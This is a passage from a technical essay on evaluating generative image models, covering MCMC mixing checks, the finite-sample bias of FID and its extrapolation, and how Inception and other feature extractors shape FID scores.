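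There is not always a gap between the two kinds of sample. The physics study *Combining complex Langevin dynamics with score-based and energy-based diffusion models* (2025) used energies from ten trained diffusion models in a Metropolis–Hastings simulation, and the results agreed well with those of the other samplers. Where there is a gap, a long-run failure is a real defect in the lowest-level energy but is little evidence about the pictures or molecules that the diffusion model generates in the ordinary way. The molecular systems are also far smaller than images, with only 15 coordinates for five atoms.

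### Checks on the sampler and the chains

An easy way to check mixing is to start chains from several places. If one set starts from cats, another from dogs and a third from real images, similar final proportions would be good evidence of mixing. Chains started from noise are also useful, and they revealed the wrong proportions in Zhang and colleagues' first example. But these chains may get stuck among unrealistic images that have almost no probability mass, so bad images from noise do not prove that the density is bad.

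Researchers can also compare chains with each other. The usual statistic, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992, is for long chains approximately

$$\hat{R} \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{B}{W}},$$

where $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $B$ is the variance of the chains' means. It is close to 1 when the chains agree. If three quarters of the chains stay around −2 and a quarter around 2, as in Zhang and colleagues' data, $W$ is 0.01 and $B$ is about 3, so $\hat{R}$ is about 17. The pooled samples have exactly the right mean and variance, and their Fréchet distance from the data is 0. The statistic fails if every chain starts in the same mode, so it needs varied starting points as well. For images, it could be computed on the energy and on a few Inception features.

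The accept-or-reject step would remove the finite-step error, though *A Langevin sampling algorithm inspired by the Adam optimizer* (2025) notes that it can add substantial computation. On a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian with equal width in every direction, a chain accepts about 39% of proposals when the step size is half the width, and almost none when it equals the width. Hill and colleagues' step size is half the width of their presumed data noise, so the correction looks practical for their models.

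A high acceptance rate does not show that a chain mixes. In *Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo for Flow ODE Sampling* (2026), a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain on a 100-dimensional target with five modes accepted 97.5% of its proposals and never left one mode. A very low rate is also misleading, because a chain that rejects every proposal returns its starting images unchanged and passes any test of realism. Long-run results should therefore include the acceptance rate and a measure of how far the images moved.

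Tempering addresses mixing directly by running some chains on a flattened density, proportional to $\exp(-U/T)$ with a temperature $T$ above 1, and letting them exchange positions with chains at $T = 1$. Flattening lowers the barriers between modes, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it cannot help if the density between two modes is exactly zero, because the density there stays zero at every temperature.

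Raising the temperature can also fail in thousands of dimensions, because it changes each mode's share of the mass. Take two Gaussian modes with equal mass in 3,072 dimensions, one of them 1% wider in every direction. At $T = 2$, the wider mode holds about 4 million times as much mass as the narrower one, so the hot chains almost never visit the narrower mode and cannot carry samples into it. Zhang and colleagues' noise levels avoid this, because adding noise to the data spreads out each mode without changing its share of the mass. But a model has to learn the noisy energies during training, and an ordinary EBM has only one energy to sample from.

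## How does the number of samples change FID?

FID computed from a limited number of images is too high on average, even when the model is perfect. This finite-sample bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of images. For generators of small colour photographs, the bias is about 0.7 points at 50,000 images and 6 or 7 points at 5,000, the number that Hill and colleagues used for their long chains.

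### Why a perfect model scores above zero

The mean and covariance of a finite sample from a perfect model always differ slightly from the true values. Because FID cannot be negative, an error in any direction raises the score, so the errors do not cancel out over repeated samples.

A simple case gives the size of the effect. Suppose the real features follow a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, and a researcher knows its mean (zero) and its covariance (the identity matrix $I$) exactly. A perfect model supplies $n$ independent samples from the same Gaussian. Their mean is $\hat\mu$ and their covariance is $S = I + H$, where $H$ is the random error. The FID formula becomes

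$$\|\hat\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(I + S - 2S^{1/2}\right) = \|\hat\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left[(S^{1/2} - I)^2\right].$$

When $H$ is small, $S^{1/2}$ is approximately $I + H/2$, so the trace is about a quarter of the sum of the squares of all the entries in $H$. The average square is $2/n$ for each of the $d$ diagonal entries and $1/n$ for each of the $d(d-1)$ others. These add up to $d(d+1)/n$. The sample mean contributes another $1/n$ for each feature, so

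$$\text{average FID} \approx \frac{d(d+1)}{4n} + \frac{d}{n}.$$

With FID's 2,048 features, the first term is about 21 at 50,000 images and about 210 at 5,000, while the second is only 0.04 and 0.4, respectively. Chen and colleagues, in their paper on estimating FID from limited samples, also give the smaller terms that this approximation leaves out. Those terms add about 12 at 5,000 images.

Nearly all of this bias comes from chance correlations between pairs of features. Two unrelated features still show some correlation in any finite sample, typically about 0.0045, positive or negative, at 50,000 images. Each pair adds 0.00001 to the score on average, but there are 2.1 million pairs, so together they add about 21.

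### Why real features give a smaller bias

Real Inception features have most of their variance in a few directions. Suppose a perfect model's features have variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, with directions chosen so that they are uncorrelated. Chen and colleagues' expansion then gives each pair of directions an average contribution of

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}.$$

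This is always less than the smaller variance divided by $n$, so a direction with almost no variance adds almost nothing, whichever direction it is paired with.

If a total variance $V$ is spread evenly over $k$ directions, the covariance part of the bias is $V(k+1)/(4n)$. For example, a total variance of 2,048 gives a bias of 21 at 50,000 images if it is spread over all 2,048 directions, but only 1 if it is spread over 100 of them. Doubling the total variance doubles this bias.

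Chen and colleagues measured the bias on seven image generators trained on ImageNet. They estimated each generator's true FID from 300,000 images, then compared it with scores from smaller sets of new images. The ordinary FID was off by 3.59 on average at 10,000 images and by 0.63 at 50,000.

An error of 0.63 is small compared with the long-run scores of 37 to 82 that Hill and colleagues reported, but it is large for the best modern generators. One of the seven has a published FID of 0.97 but an estimated true FID of 0.33. If the published score came from a comparable calculation, about two thirds of it is bias.

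The same problem occurs with real photographs. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which come from the same collection and should have a true FID near zero. At 10,000 images, the estimate was still about 8.1 and falling. Their alternative, the Kernel Inception Distance, was already close to zero at 2,000 images.

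### Why the bias can reverse a ranking

The bias in FID from a limited sample differs between models, so it can distort comparisons. It grows with the variance of the generated features, so a limited sample raises FID less for a model with too little variety.

In the standard Gaussian example, with 2,048 features and 5,000 samples, a perfect model scores about 210 on average. A model whose features have a standard deviation 5% too small in every direction has a true FID of $2{,}048 \times 0.05^2 \approx 5.1$. But its bias is 5% smaller, so it scores about 205, which is better than the perfect model. The same effect probably explains why shrinking real Inception features by 10% slightly improved their FID at 2,500 images in the experiment described earlier.

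Bińkowski and colleagues built an example with 2,048 features in which the worse of two models reliably gets the better score even at 50,000 samples. They also warn that the scores barely vary from one set of samples to the next, which can make a badly biased estimate look precise.

They prove, too, that no formula can remove the bias completely for every distribution. A single feature is enough to see why. Let it equal 1 with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. Whatever statistic a researcher computes from $n$ samples, its average is a polynomial in $\alpha$, because each possible set of outcomes has a probability of the form $\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$. The true Fréchet distance from a standard normal is

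$$1 + \alpha - 2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

which is not a polynomial. No statistic can therefore have the right average for every $\alpha$. A polynomial can come very close to this curve, however, so the result leaves room for estimators with very little bias.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the problem arises with trained models. They plotted FID against $1/n$ for several GANs and found nearly straight lines with very different slopes. Of two separately trained GANs with the same architecture, one had the lower FID at some sample sizes and the other at others. Using the same $n$ for both models does not fix this, because their order depends on the choice of $n$.

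### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

The straight lines suggest a remedy. If the average FID from $n$ images is

$$\mathrm{FID}(n) \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{n},$$

where $K$ depends on the model, then scores at several values of $n$ determine both $K$ and the true value $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$.

Chong and Forsyth generate 50,000 images and compute FID on 15 subsets of evenly spaced sizes from 5,000 to 50,000. They fit a line to the scores against $1/n$ and take its value at $1/n = 0$. To check the method, they used 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, and the predictions were close to the measured scores.

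Chen and colleagues describe a simpler version. Split $N$ images into one group of $N/3$ and another of $2N/3$, and compute

$$2\cdot\mathrm{FID}(2N/3) - \mathrm{FID}(N/3).$$

The bias terms are $2 \times 3K/(2N)$ and $3K/N$, so they cancel whatever $K$ is, but the combination has more random variation. If the variance of each score is proportional to $1/n$, the combination has nine times the variance of one FID on all $N$ images, or three times the standard deviation. Fitting 15 overlapping subsets is much less noisy. They calculate that it raises the leading part of the variance by only about a third, and that giving larger subsets more weight cuts the increase to about 14%.

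A straight line ignores the terms in $1/n^2$ and beyond. Second-order extrapolation fits a curve that includes the $1/n^2$ term, and higher orders add further terms. The group also developed an estimator called relative Taylor debiasing, which avoids fitting a curve to the bias. To see how it works, suppose $\bar{x}$ estimates an unknown mean. Then $\bar{x}^2$ is too high on average, because it includes the square of the error in $\bar{x}$, which is never negative. Multiplying two averages from separate groups of samples avoids this bias, because their errors are independent. The estimator applies the same idea to the terms in the expansion of the FID formula.

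For Gaussian features, scaled so that no direction has a variance above 1, Chen and colleagues prove how the worst-case error of each method grows. The last column gives the number of images needed for a fixed error when $d = 2{,}048$, ignoring constant factors:

| Estimator | Error with $n$ images | Images needed | At $d = 2{,}048$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FID | $\sqrt{d/n} + d^2/n$ | $d^2$ | 4.2 million |
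| Straight-line extrapolation | $\sqrt{d/n} + d^3/n^2$ | $d^{3/2}$ | 93,000 |
| Second-order extrapolation | $\sqrt{d/n} + d^4/n^3$ | $d^{4/3}$ | 26,000 |
| Relative Taylor debiasing | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $d$ | 2,048 |

The term $\sqrt{d/n}$ is random error, which no method can avoid, and the other term is bias. The image counts are useful only for comparing the methods, because they leave out constants that could be large and because Inception features are easier than the worst case.

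On the seven ImageNet generators, the average errors were:

| Images | Ordinary FID | Straight-line extrapolation | Second-order extrapolation | Relative Taylor debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.588 | 0.211 | 0.137 | 101.592 |
| 20,000 | 1.724 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.490 |
| 50,000 | 0.629 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.079 |

Second-order extrapolation with 10,000 images was about as accurate as the older straight-line method with 50,000. Relative Taylor debiasing has the best guarantee and was the most accurate method at 50,000 images, but it was too inaccurate to use at 10,000. The errors were measured against values that Taylor debiasing itself produced from 300,000 images, which could favour it slightly, but it was also the most accurate at 50,000 when the reference values came from the other two methods.

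Extrapolation can also overcorrect. In a test on Gaussians with 5,000 dimensions, 100,000 samples and a true distance of 5, the ordinary estimate averaged 37.9 and the straight-line extrapolation −9.1, an impossible value for a squared distance. Second-order extrapolation gave 6.9 and relative Taylor debiasing 4.9. The smallest subsets had only 5,000 samples, as many as there were dimensions, so the terms that a straight line ignores were large.

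### Rankings that stayed the same

Changing the sample size does not always change how FID ranks results. Khan (2026), in *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?*, tested ways of sampling from diffusion models and had eight CIFAR-10 results at both 25,000 and 50,000 images. The ranking was identical at both sizes. FID was 0.35 to 0.82 higher at 25,000 images, with an average difference of 0.66. Khan concludes that the smaller sample adds a roughly constant amount to FID and preserves the ranking.

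That conclusion is reasonable for those eight results. They all come from one trained network with two sampling methods, so similar biases are unsurprising, and most of the gaps between their scores are much larger than the differences in bias. The two closest scores at 50,000 images were 15.28 and 15.80, a gap of 0.52.

At 25,000 images, however, that gap narrowed to 0.36. If both scores kept following their straight lines, the order would reverse at about 12,000 images, and at 5,000 the worse method would lead by almost a point. The gap changed by 0.16, which is not much larger than the sampling noise, so the crossing point is very uncertain. Still, an unchanged ranking at 25,000 doesn't guarantee the same ranking at 5,000.

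Khan's figures can also be used to check the $1/n$ rule. One of the eight results scored 21.88 at 50,000 images and 22.60 at 25,000, which implies a true FID of $2 \times 21.88 - 22.60 = 21.16$ and a predicted score of 24.8 at 10,000. The measured score was 24.37. The difference of about 0.4 is similar to the standard deviation from random variation at that size, which is roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The same rule predicts a score of about 28.4 at 5,000 images, about 6.5 points above the score at 50,000.

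### What this means for long chains

Long-run tests probably use small samples because every image needs its own long chain. Five thousand chains of 100,000 steps take 500 million gradient evaluations, and chains of 1 million steps take 5 billion. Hill and colleagues' short-run test used 50,000 images and 350 steps, or 17.5 million evaluations. On hardware that computes 10,000 image gradients per second, the short-run test would take half an hour, the 100,000-step test 14 hours and the 1-million-step test almost six days. Running the 1-million-step test with 50,000 images would take about 58 days.

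Correcting for this bias helps compare scores from papers that used different numbers of images. If the long-run EBM has a slope close to the average in Khan's comparison, about 33,000, then using 5,000 images inflates its score by about 6.6 and using 50,000 inflates it by 0.7. Hill and colleagues' CIFAR-10 score of 49.2, from 5,000 images, would then be about 43 with 50,000. Gao and colleagues' recovery-likelihood model scored 24.89 with 50,000 images, so sample size probably accounts for about 6 of the 24 points between them. The rest reflects real differences in the images, though the two tests also ran their chains differently.

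The bias could also change as a chain gets longer. Hill and colleagues' CIFAR-10 FID rose from 49.2 to 51.7 between 100,000 and 1 million steps. If the longer chains produce features with more variance, for example because some images have extreme colours, the bias rises too. The slope would have to rise by 12,500 to explain the whole increase. That is possible, since the slopes implied by the eight diffusion results range from about 17,500 to 41,000, although some of that range is sampling noise.

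Extrapolation takes almost no time compared with running the chains, since Chen and colleagues' estimators take two seconds or less on 50,000 images. But neither their ImageNet tests nor Chong and Forsyth's use subsets smaller than 5,000 images, so the method as tested needs more than 5,000 images in total. Ten thousand chains would be a better target, and running them for 100,000 steps would take 1 billion evaluations. The error could be larger than on ImageNet, where all the generators had a true FID below 2, because random variation increases when the model's covariance is far from the data's.

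Chong and Forsyth also reduce random variation by using evenly spaced input noise for a GAN instead of independent noise. This lowered the standard deviation of one GAN's FID from 0.058 to 0.044. The method seems hard to apply to a long chain, which draws about 307 million random numbers for a single 32 by 32 colour image.

A tempting way to save computation is to keep several images from each chain. These images are correlated, so they count for fewer than the same number of independent ones. For $n$ images from one chain, the effective number for estimating a mean is

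$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}(1 - t/n)\rho_t},$$

where $\rho_t$ is the correlation between feature values $t$ images apart. Suppose a chain on the standard Gaussian continues past step 100,000 with a step size of 0.01, and a researcher saves ten images at intervals of 10,000 steps. Neighbouring images have a correlation of 0.61, and the ten count as about three independent images for the mean. For covariances the formula uses $\rho_t^2$ instead, and they count as about five. Saving extra images is still worthwhile here, because ten images take 190,000 steps and five separate chains would take 500,000.

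Taking several images from each chain helps little if the chains cannot move between modes. A chain that stays among cat images produces only cats, so ten images from each of 500 chains estimate the share of cats no more accurately than one image from each.

Correlated images also make extrapolation remove only part of the bias. The usual method draws random subsets of all the images, so small subsets contain few images from the same chain and look almost independent. This makes the slope of the fitted line too shallow. Choosing whole chains for each subset, instead of individual images, avoids this problem.

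### Reporting a long-run FID

Reports of a long-run FID should state the number of images and the number of chains that produced them. Every model and chain length in a comparison needs the same number of images, and so does the baseline of real images. Drawing 5,000 baseline images at random from a reference set of 50,000, instead of using held-out images, lowers the bias by about 10% because the two sets overlap.

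Subtracting the baseline from the model's score removes only part of the bias, because the bias has a different slope for real images than for model samples. Reporting the ordinary score and the extrapolated score side by side is better. The ordinary score can be compared with older work at the same $n$, and a large difference between the two scores indicates that the sample was small.

The spread should come from fresh chains with new starting images and new noise. Reshuffling the same images for another extrapolation is not enough, since every repeat shares any errors in the original sample. Separately trained models are better still, since Dufour and colleagues found that retraining can change FID more than drawing new samples does.

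The spread of FID scores across repeated runs does not measure their bias. Chong and Forsyth found standard deviations of only 0.04 to 0.06 over 50 runs for GANs at 50,000 images, about a tenth of the bias that Chen and colleagues measured at that size.

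## How does the choice of feature extractor change FID?

Generating more images reduces FID's bias, but the score still depends on Inception-v3. A difference between two sets of images affects FID only if it changes the mean or covariance of that network's features. Because researchers trained the network to name objects in photographs, its features respond strongly to some trivial details and weakly to some obvious defects.

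### What Inception-v3 learned to detect

The last layer of Inception-v3 turns an image's 2,048 features $f$ into one score per ImageNet category:

$$s = Wf + b.$$

Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one category, $b$ is a list of constants, and the network predicts the category with the highest score. Training raises the score of the correct category. It therefore encourages a feature to respond to something in an image only if the response helps tell the categories apart.

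Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, argue that the features correspond almost directly to the categories. They computed two Fréchet distances, one from $f$ and one from $s$, for a GAN saved at different points in its training, and found that the two were almost perfectly correlated. They also point out that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, and that the feature sets known to agree with human perception are far larger, with about 6 million numbers that include positional information.

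To find which parts of an image affect FID, the same team computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and measured how sensitive the score was to each part of the added image. On FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs, the sensitive parts were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no category for faces or people, so the network responds to things like seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. On images of cats, which have several ImageNet categories, the sensitive parts were mostly on the animal.

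Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, made similar maps for other networks. A newer classifier, trained on a version of ImageNet with far more categories, had much the same problem. This suggests that the problem comes from training on categories, not from the age of Inception-v3.

FID also depends on which weights the network uses. The software libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch distribute Inception-v3 with different weights. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored portraits from one GAN and got an FID of 5.30 with TensorFlow's weights and 3.69 with PyTorch's.

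### Lowering FID without better images

If the features mostly encode categories, a generator could lower its FID by matching how often each category appears. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this with StyleGAN2. They sorted its images by Inception-v3's top predicted category, then kept only as many from each category as the real images contained. FID fell by about 10% on each of five datasets.

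They then searched for a better selection. They generated 250,000 candidate images, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimise FID. Finally, they drew 50,000 images at random, with each image's chance of selection proportional to its weight. The generator and its images stayed the same, and only the frequency of each image changed. To check whether the selection had really improved, they also computed the Fréchet distance with three other extractors. The results for the portraits were:

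| Extractor | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% |
| ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37% |
| SwAV, trained without category labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −13% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

The Fréchet distance fell less when the extractor's training had less to do with ImageNet categories. Images with visible defects were about as common among those with the highest weights as among those with the lowest. The Kernel Inception Distance, which applies a different formula to the same features, fell by 88%, so changing only the formula did not help.

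This result is harder to interpret for a density model than for an image generator. A density model should produce each kind of image in the right proportion, so a better mix would be an improvement. But if the selection had improved the mix in general, the CLIP distance should have fallen by much more than 4%. Most of the gain in FID came from matching how often portraits happened to trigger categories such as "seat belt".

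Across the five datasets, the search lowered FID by 3.5 to 9.4 points. Hill and colleagues' long-run scores rose by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on CelebA between 100,000 and 1 million steps. Drift in the mix of categories could explain increases of that size, although a deliberate search probably finds larger effects than a Markov chain would produce by accident.

The same problem can arise without a deliberate search. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose training uses an ImageNet classifier to help tell real images from generated ones. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that its portraits had visibly more distorted faces than StyleGAN2's and a much worse CLIP distance, even though the two models had roughly equal FID. They think the classifier led the generator to copy the ImageNet-like details of the training photographs.

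They still consider FID useful because large values are a fairly reliable sign that training has failed, and because it tracks the progress of a single training run well. They base this partly on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 models. But they warn about comparing models with different architectures or training methods. By that standard, following one energy-based model's FID along a chain is safer than ranking an energy-based model against a GAN.

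### Comparisons with human judgment

Stein and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest human study of generated images up to that time. They collected 100,000 images from each of 41 models, including GANs, diffusion models and a normalising flow. Of these models, 13 were trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ and 8 on photographs of bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers, each judging whether a single image was real (from the training set) or generated. A model's score was the share of wrong answers, so a higher score meant more convincing images.

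People mistook samples from diffusion models for real images most often on every dataset except FFHQ, where diffusion models tied with GANs. FID still often ranked GANs ahead of diffusion models. Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between the human scores and any common measure based on Inception features, except on CIFAR-10.

They tested two other explanations for the disagreement. FID rewards variety as well as realism, so the diffusion models' images might have been realistic but repetitive. However, differences in variety within each ImageNet category did not explain the rankings. People might have mistaken rare but real images for fakes, but the human ratings of real photographs showed no sign of this.

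Changing the extractor made a large difference, whereas the ordinary Fréchet distance, its extrapolated version and a kernel distance ranked the models almost identically when they used the same extractor. The Fréchet distance agreed much better with human judgments when it used DINOv2 instead of Inception-v3. DINOv2 is a network trained without labels to give consistent outputs for different views of the same image. CLIP also did much better than Inception-v3, as did MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2 partly because its sensitivity maps covered both the main object and the rest of the scene.

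This is good evidence that DINOv2 features are better for judging realism, but the participants never judged whether a model produced different kinds of images in the right proportions, which a test of probability mass must also measure. The Fréchet distance also still compares only means and covariances, whichever extractor is used. Chen constructed sets of features that made it misleading on both Inception-v3 and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

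The CIFAR-10 exception matters because much of the long-run evidence comes from that dataset. The models that Stein and colleagues tested on it had FIDs from 1.8 to 48.3. The normalising flow had the highest FID, and its samples also fooled people least. FID can match human judgement more easily across such a wide range. Hill and colleagues' long-run score, which would be about 43 with 50,000 images, is near the top of that range. Stein and colleagues' results therefore support using FID to recognise poor CIFAR-10 samples. They give less support for the other two long-run scores, because FID with Inception features matched human judgement poorly on FFHQ's faces and on ImageNet.

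### Resizing and compression

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) showed in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* how much the method of resizing images for Inception-v3 can affect FID. When a program shrinks a 1,024-pixel-wide photograph to 299 pixels, each new pixel should average a region about 3.4 pixels wide. Some standard programs use the same narrow region however much they shrink the image, so they skip part of the picture and fine details such as hair become jagged.

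Parmar and colleagues shrank the same portrait photographs in different ways and compared the results. The FID between photographs shrunk with proper averaging and those shrunk with PyTorch's default method was 4.36. StyleGAN2's portraits scored 2.98 against the real ones when both sets were shrunk with proper averaging. The resizing method therefore changed the features more than replacing real faces with generated ones did.

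JPEG compression can change FID even more. Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel portraits as JPEG files at quality 75, a common default, and compared them with uncompressed copies. The two sets looked the same, but the FID between them was about 21. On a dataset of church photographs that its creators had stored as JPEG files, compressing StyleGAN2's output lowered its FID from 4.00 to 3.48. Compression removed information from the generated images but brought their low-level statistics closer to those of the training files.

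Parmar and colleagues concentrate on shrinking images, but CIFAR-10 images need enlarging. Enlarging discards nothing, so the narrow-averaging problem does not arise. However, the program has to fill in about 87 pixels for every original one, which makes the picture smooth. A picture 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16 light-and-dark cycles from one side to the other, whereas a 299-pixel photograph can hold about 150, so Inception-v3 receives much blurrier images than those it learned from. The real and generated images are both blurred this way, so the blur does not itself create a difference between the two sets, but it leaves the network less fine texture to use.

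Enlarging an image also preserves errors in individual pixels. In a 32 by 32 image, an error in one pixel becomes a blurred spot about nine pixels wide. Parmar and colleagues found that JPEG compression raised FID more for smaller images, because shrinking large images averages out some of the damage.

Long-run samples can contain noise by design. Hill and colleagues presumably added noise to their training images with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from −1 to 1. A model that has learned the noisy images correctly will produce samples with the same noise. If the reference photographs are clean, some of the FID will come from this noise rather than from a fault in the density. Adding noise with the same standard deviation to the reference images would remove this difference between the two sets.

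### Training generators on the Fréchet distance

When a generator trains directly on a Fréchet distance, it can exploit whatever the extractor misses. An accurate distance needs tens of thousands of images, too many for a training step to compute gradients through. Yang and colleagues therefore kept running averages of the generated features' statistics. Each batch of 1,024 new images updates the averages, and the gradient passes only through that batch. Without the running averages, the same training raised a small generator's FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

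They then trained that small generator on different extractors. They measured each version by averaging the ratio described earlier, of the generator's distance to that of real validation images, over six extractors: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt (a newer classifier), DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP, which like CLIP learns from captions. The results on ImageNet were:

| Images | FID | Six-extractor ratio |
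|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| Generator before the extra training | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Trained on Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| Trained on DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| Trained on MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| Trained on SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| Trained on SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |

Training the generator on SigLIP more than doubled its FID. The six-extractor ratio fell by more than half, and the pictures showed better object structure than those from the generator with the lowest FID. SigLIP is one of the six extractors, so some of the drop in the ratio was guaranteed, but the average over the other five still fell from 10.2 to 6.3. Distances rose on the two ordinary classifiers, Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt, and fell on the other three extractors.

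The largest generators trained only on Inception-v3 reached an FID of 0.72, well below the 1.68 of real photographs. Yang and colleagues also asked people to choose between pairs of images, using generators trained on SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE together. People preferred these to the same generators before the extra training, but they preferred real photographs to the output of the best one. That generator had an FID of 0.77 and a six-extractor ratio of 1.89, so the ratio matched people's preference for real photographs and FID did not.

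Yang and colleagues don't treat the ratio as a replacement for human evaluation. Its value depends on which extractors go into it, and each distance still uses only means and covariances. The extractors with the largest ratios also contribute most to the average. Before the extra training, SigLIP and CLIP contributed two thirds of the total.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *AdvFD* that a generator can over-optimise a fixed set of features, which they call "Fréchet hacking". They froze a generator and searched for the single noise pattern that would lower FID most when added to every image. The pattern was clearly visible and made the images worse, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. Over-optimisation also occurred during ordinary training on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, one generator's ratio on Inception-v3 improved by 29.4%, while its ratio on CLIP, which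 it had not trained on, got 8.5% worse.

Their remedy is to train an extra extractor alongside the generator, so that the extractor keeps detecting new differences between real and generated images. For one large generator, this lowered the average ratio on three extractors not used in training from 5.46 to 3.20.

An ordinary density model never receives gradients from the extractor, so the remaining risk is the milder one of choosing checkpoints or step sizes by their FID. Reporting the distance on an extractor that had no role in that choice would show whether the improvement in FID was real.

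### Splitting the distance into directions

A distance on any extractor is easier to interpret if a researcher can tell which features produced it. Lee and Kim split the Fréchet distance using the linear map $T$ described earlier, the cheapest way of turning the real Gaussian into the generated one. For a direction $w$ in feature space (a weighted combination of features with length 1), the contribution is

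$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(w^\top(x - T(x))\big)^2\right],$$

which is the average squared distance that the map moves a point along $w$. The contributions of any full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in the real images. In the generated images, the first has its mean shifted by 1, and the second has a standard deviation of 1.5. They contribute 1 and 0.25 to FID, so the first accounts for 80% of the total. For features from an actual extractor, Lee and Kim search for the direction with the largest contribution, then the perpendicular direction with the next largest, and so on.

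They applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had an FID of 14.6 against the COCO photographs with 50 sampling steps. One direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the distance, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%. To interpret these directions, they used CLIP to sort the photographs by 24 concepts, such as a single clean subject versus a cluttered scene. For each concept, they took the difference between the average Inception features of the photographs at its two ends. The first direction corresponded mainly to how simple the composition was, and the generated images were shifted towards simple compositions. The second was a mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting. Along it, the generated images matched the photographs on average but had only 56% of their variance.

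Lee and Kim also compared eight sets of images made with 15 to 50 steps. FID rose as the number of steps increased and individual images improved, and the leading direction accounted for two thirds of that rise. When they repeated the analysis of the 50-step images on DINOv2 features, the leading direction again corresponded to simple composition and accounted for 14% of the distance.

The same method could show what changes during a long chain. A researcher could raise the colour saturation of real photographs, take the average change in their features as the saturation direction, and measure how much that direction contributes to FID at 100,000 and 1 million steps. If its contribution rose by about as much as the total FID, the chains would probably be oversaturating. If the rise came instead from directions where only the variance had shrunk, it would suggest that the samples had lost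 variety.

### Which long-run defects do Inception features register?

None of these extractor studies examined images from long Markov chains, so they give only indirect evidence about oversaturation, distorted objects and lost variety, the defects that matter most in such samples.

Severe oversaturation almost certainly raises FID. Hill and colleagues' short-run model reached its best score after about 250 steps, and its images later became defective. The effect of mild oversaturation is less certain. Inception training usually alters the brightness, saturation, hue and contrast of each photograph at random, so that the classifier learns to give the same answer despite these changes. A slight colour shift across a whole image may therefore barely change the features. DINOv2's training also alters colours, so switching to it might not help. The average and spread of the raw pixel values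 would be a simple additional check.

Saving the images can also hide part of the problem. Ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so any value outside the range becomes 0 or 255. Parmar and colleagues found that this conversion changed FID by less than 0.01, but they used GAN images. If the maximum pixel value is 1 and a chain has drifted far out of range, values of 1.1 and 5 would both be saved as 255. Reporting the share of pixels outside the range before saving would show how far the chains had drifted.

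Inception features are probably worst at detecting distorted objects, especially faces. They respond more to texture than to shape, the pooling step discards position, and the parts of a portrait they are sensitive to are mostly outside the face. Projected FastGAN, for example, produces visibly more distorted faces than StyleGAN2 at a similar FID. Of the long-run tests, the one on CelebA chains is most exposed to this weakness, so the damage to the faces could have been greater or smaller than the rise in FID suggests.

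The evidence is mixed on whether FID with Inception features detects lost variety. Stein and colleagues compared two versions of the same ImageNet diffusion model, one with much stronger guidance, a setting that pushes each image towards a typical example of its category. People found the strongly guided images more realistic, but they were much less varied. Their FID was 17.24, against 2.80 for the ordinary version, so the lost variety appears to have raised FID substantially. Strong guidance can also exaggerate colours, which may account for some of the difference. In the same study, however, GigaGAN had less variety within categories than most of the diffusion models but a better FID than most of them.

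DINOv2 also gave the strongly guided model a worse distance than the ordinary one, but that model still scored very well compared with the others. Stein and colleagues conclude that the DINOv2 distance emphasises realism more than variety. DINOv2 agrees best with human judgments of single images, but it may therefore be less sensitive than Inception when a chain drifts towards a few typical pictures. For long-run samples, it makes sense to report both the Inception and DINOv2 distances.

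A control experiment could measure these sensitivities directly. A researcher could raise the saturation of 10% of the photographs in one held-out set, warp the objects in another, and remove one category from a third. Computing the distances with several extractors, at the sample size of the long-run test, would show how large each defect must be before the score changes. This would take little computation compared with running the chains. In Stein and colleagues' study, generating the images took about 1,100 GPU hours, and computing all the measures with nine extractors took about 48.

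## Which other measures compare model samples with data?

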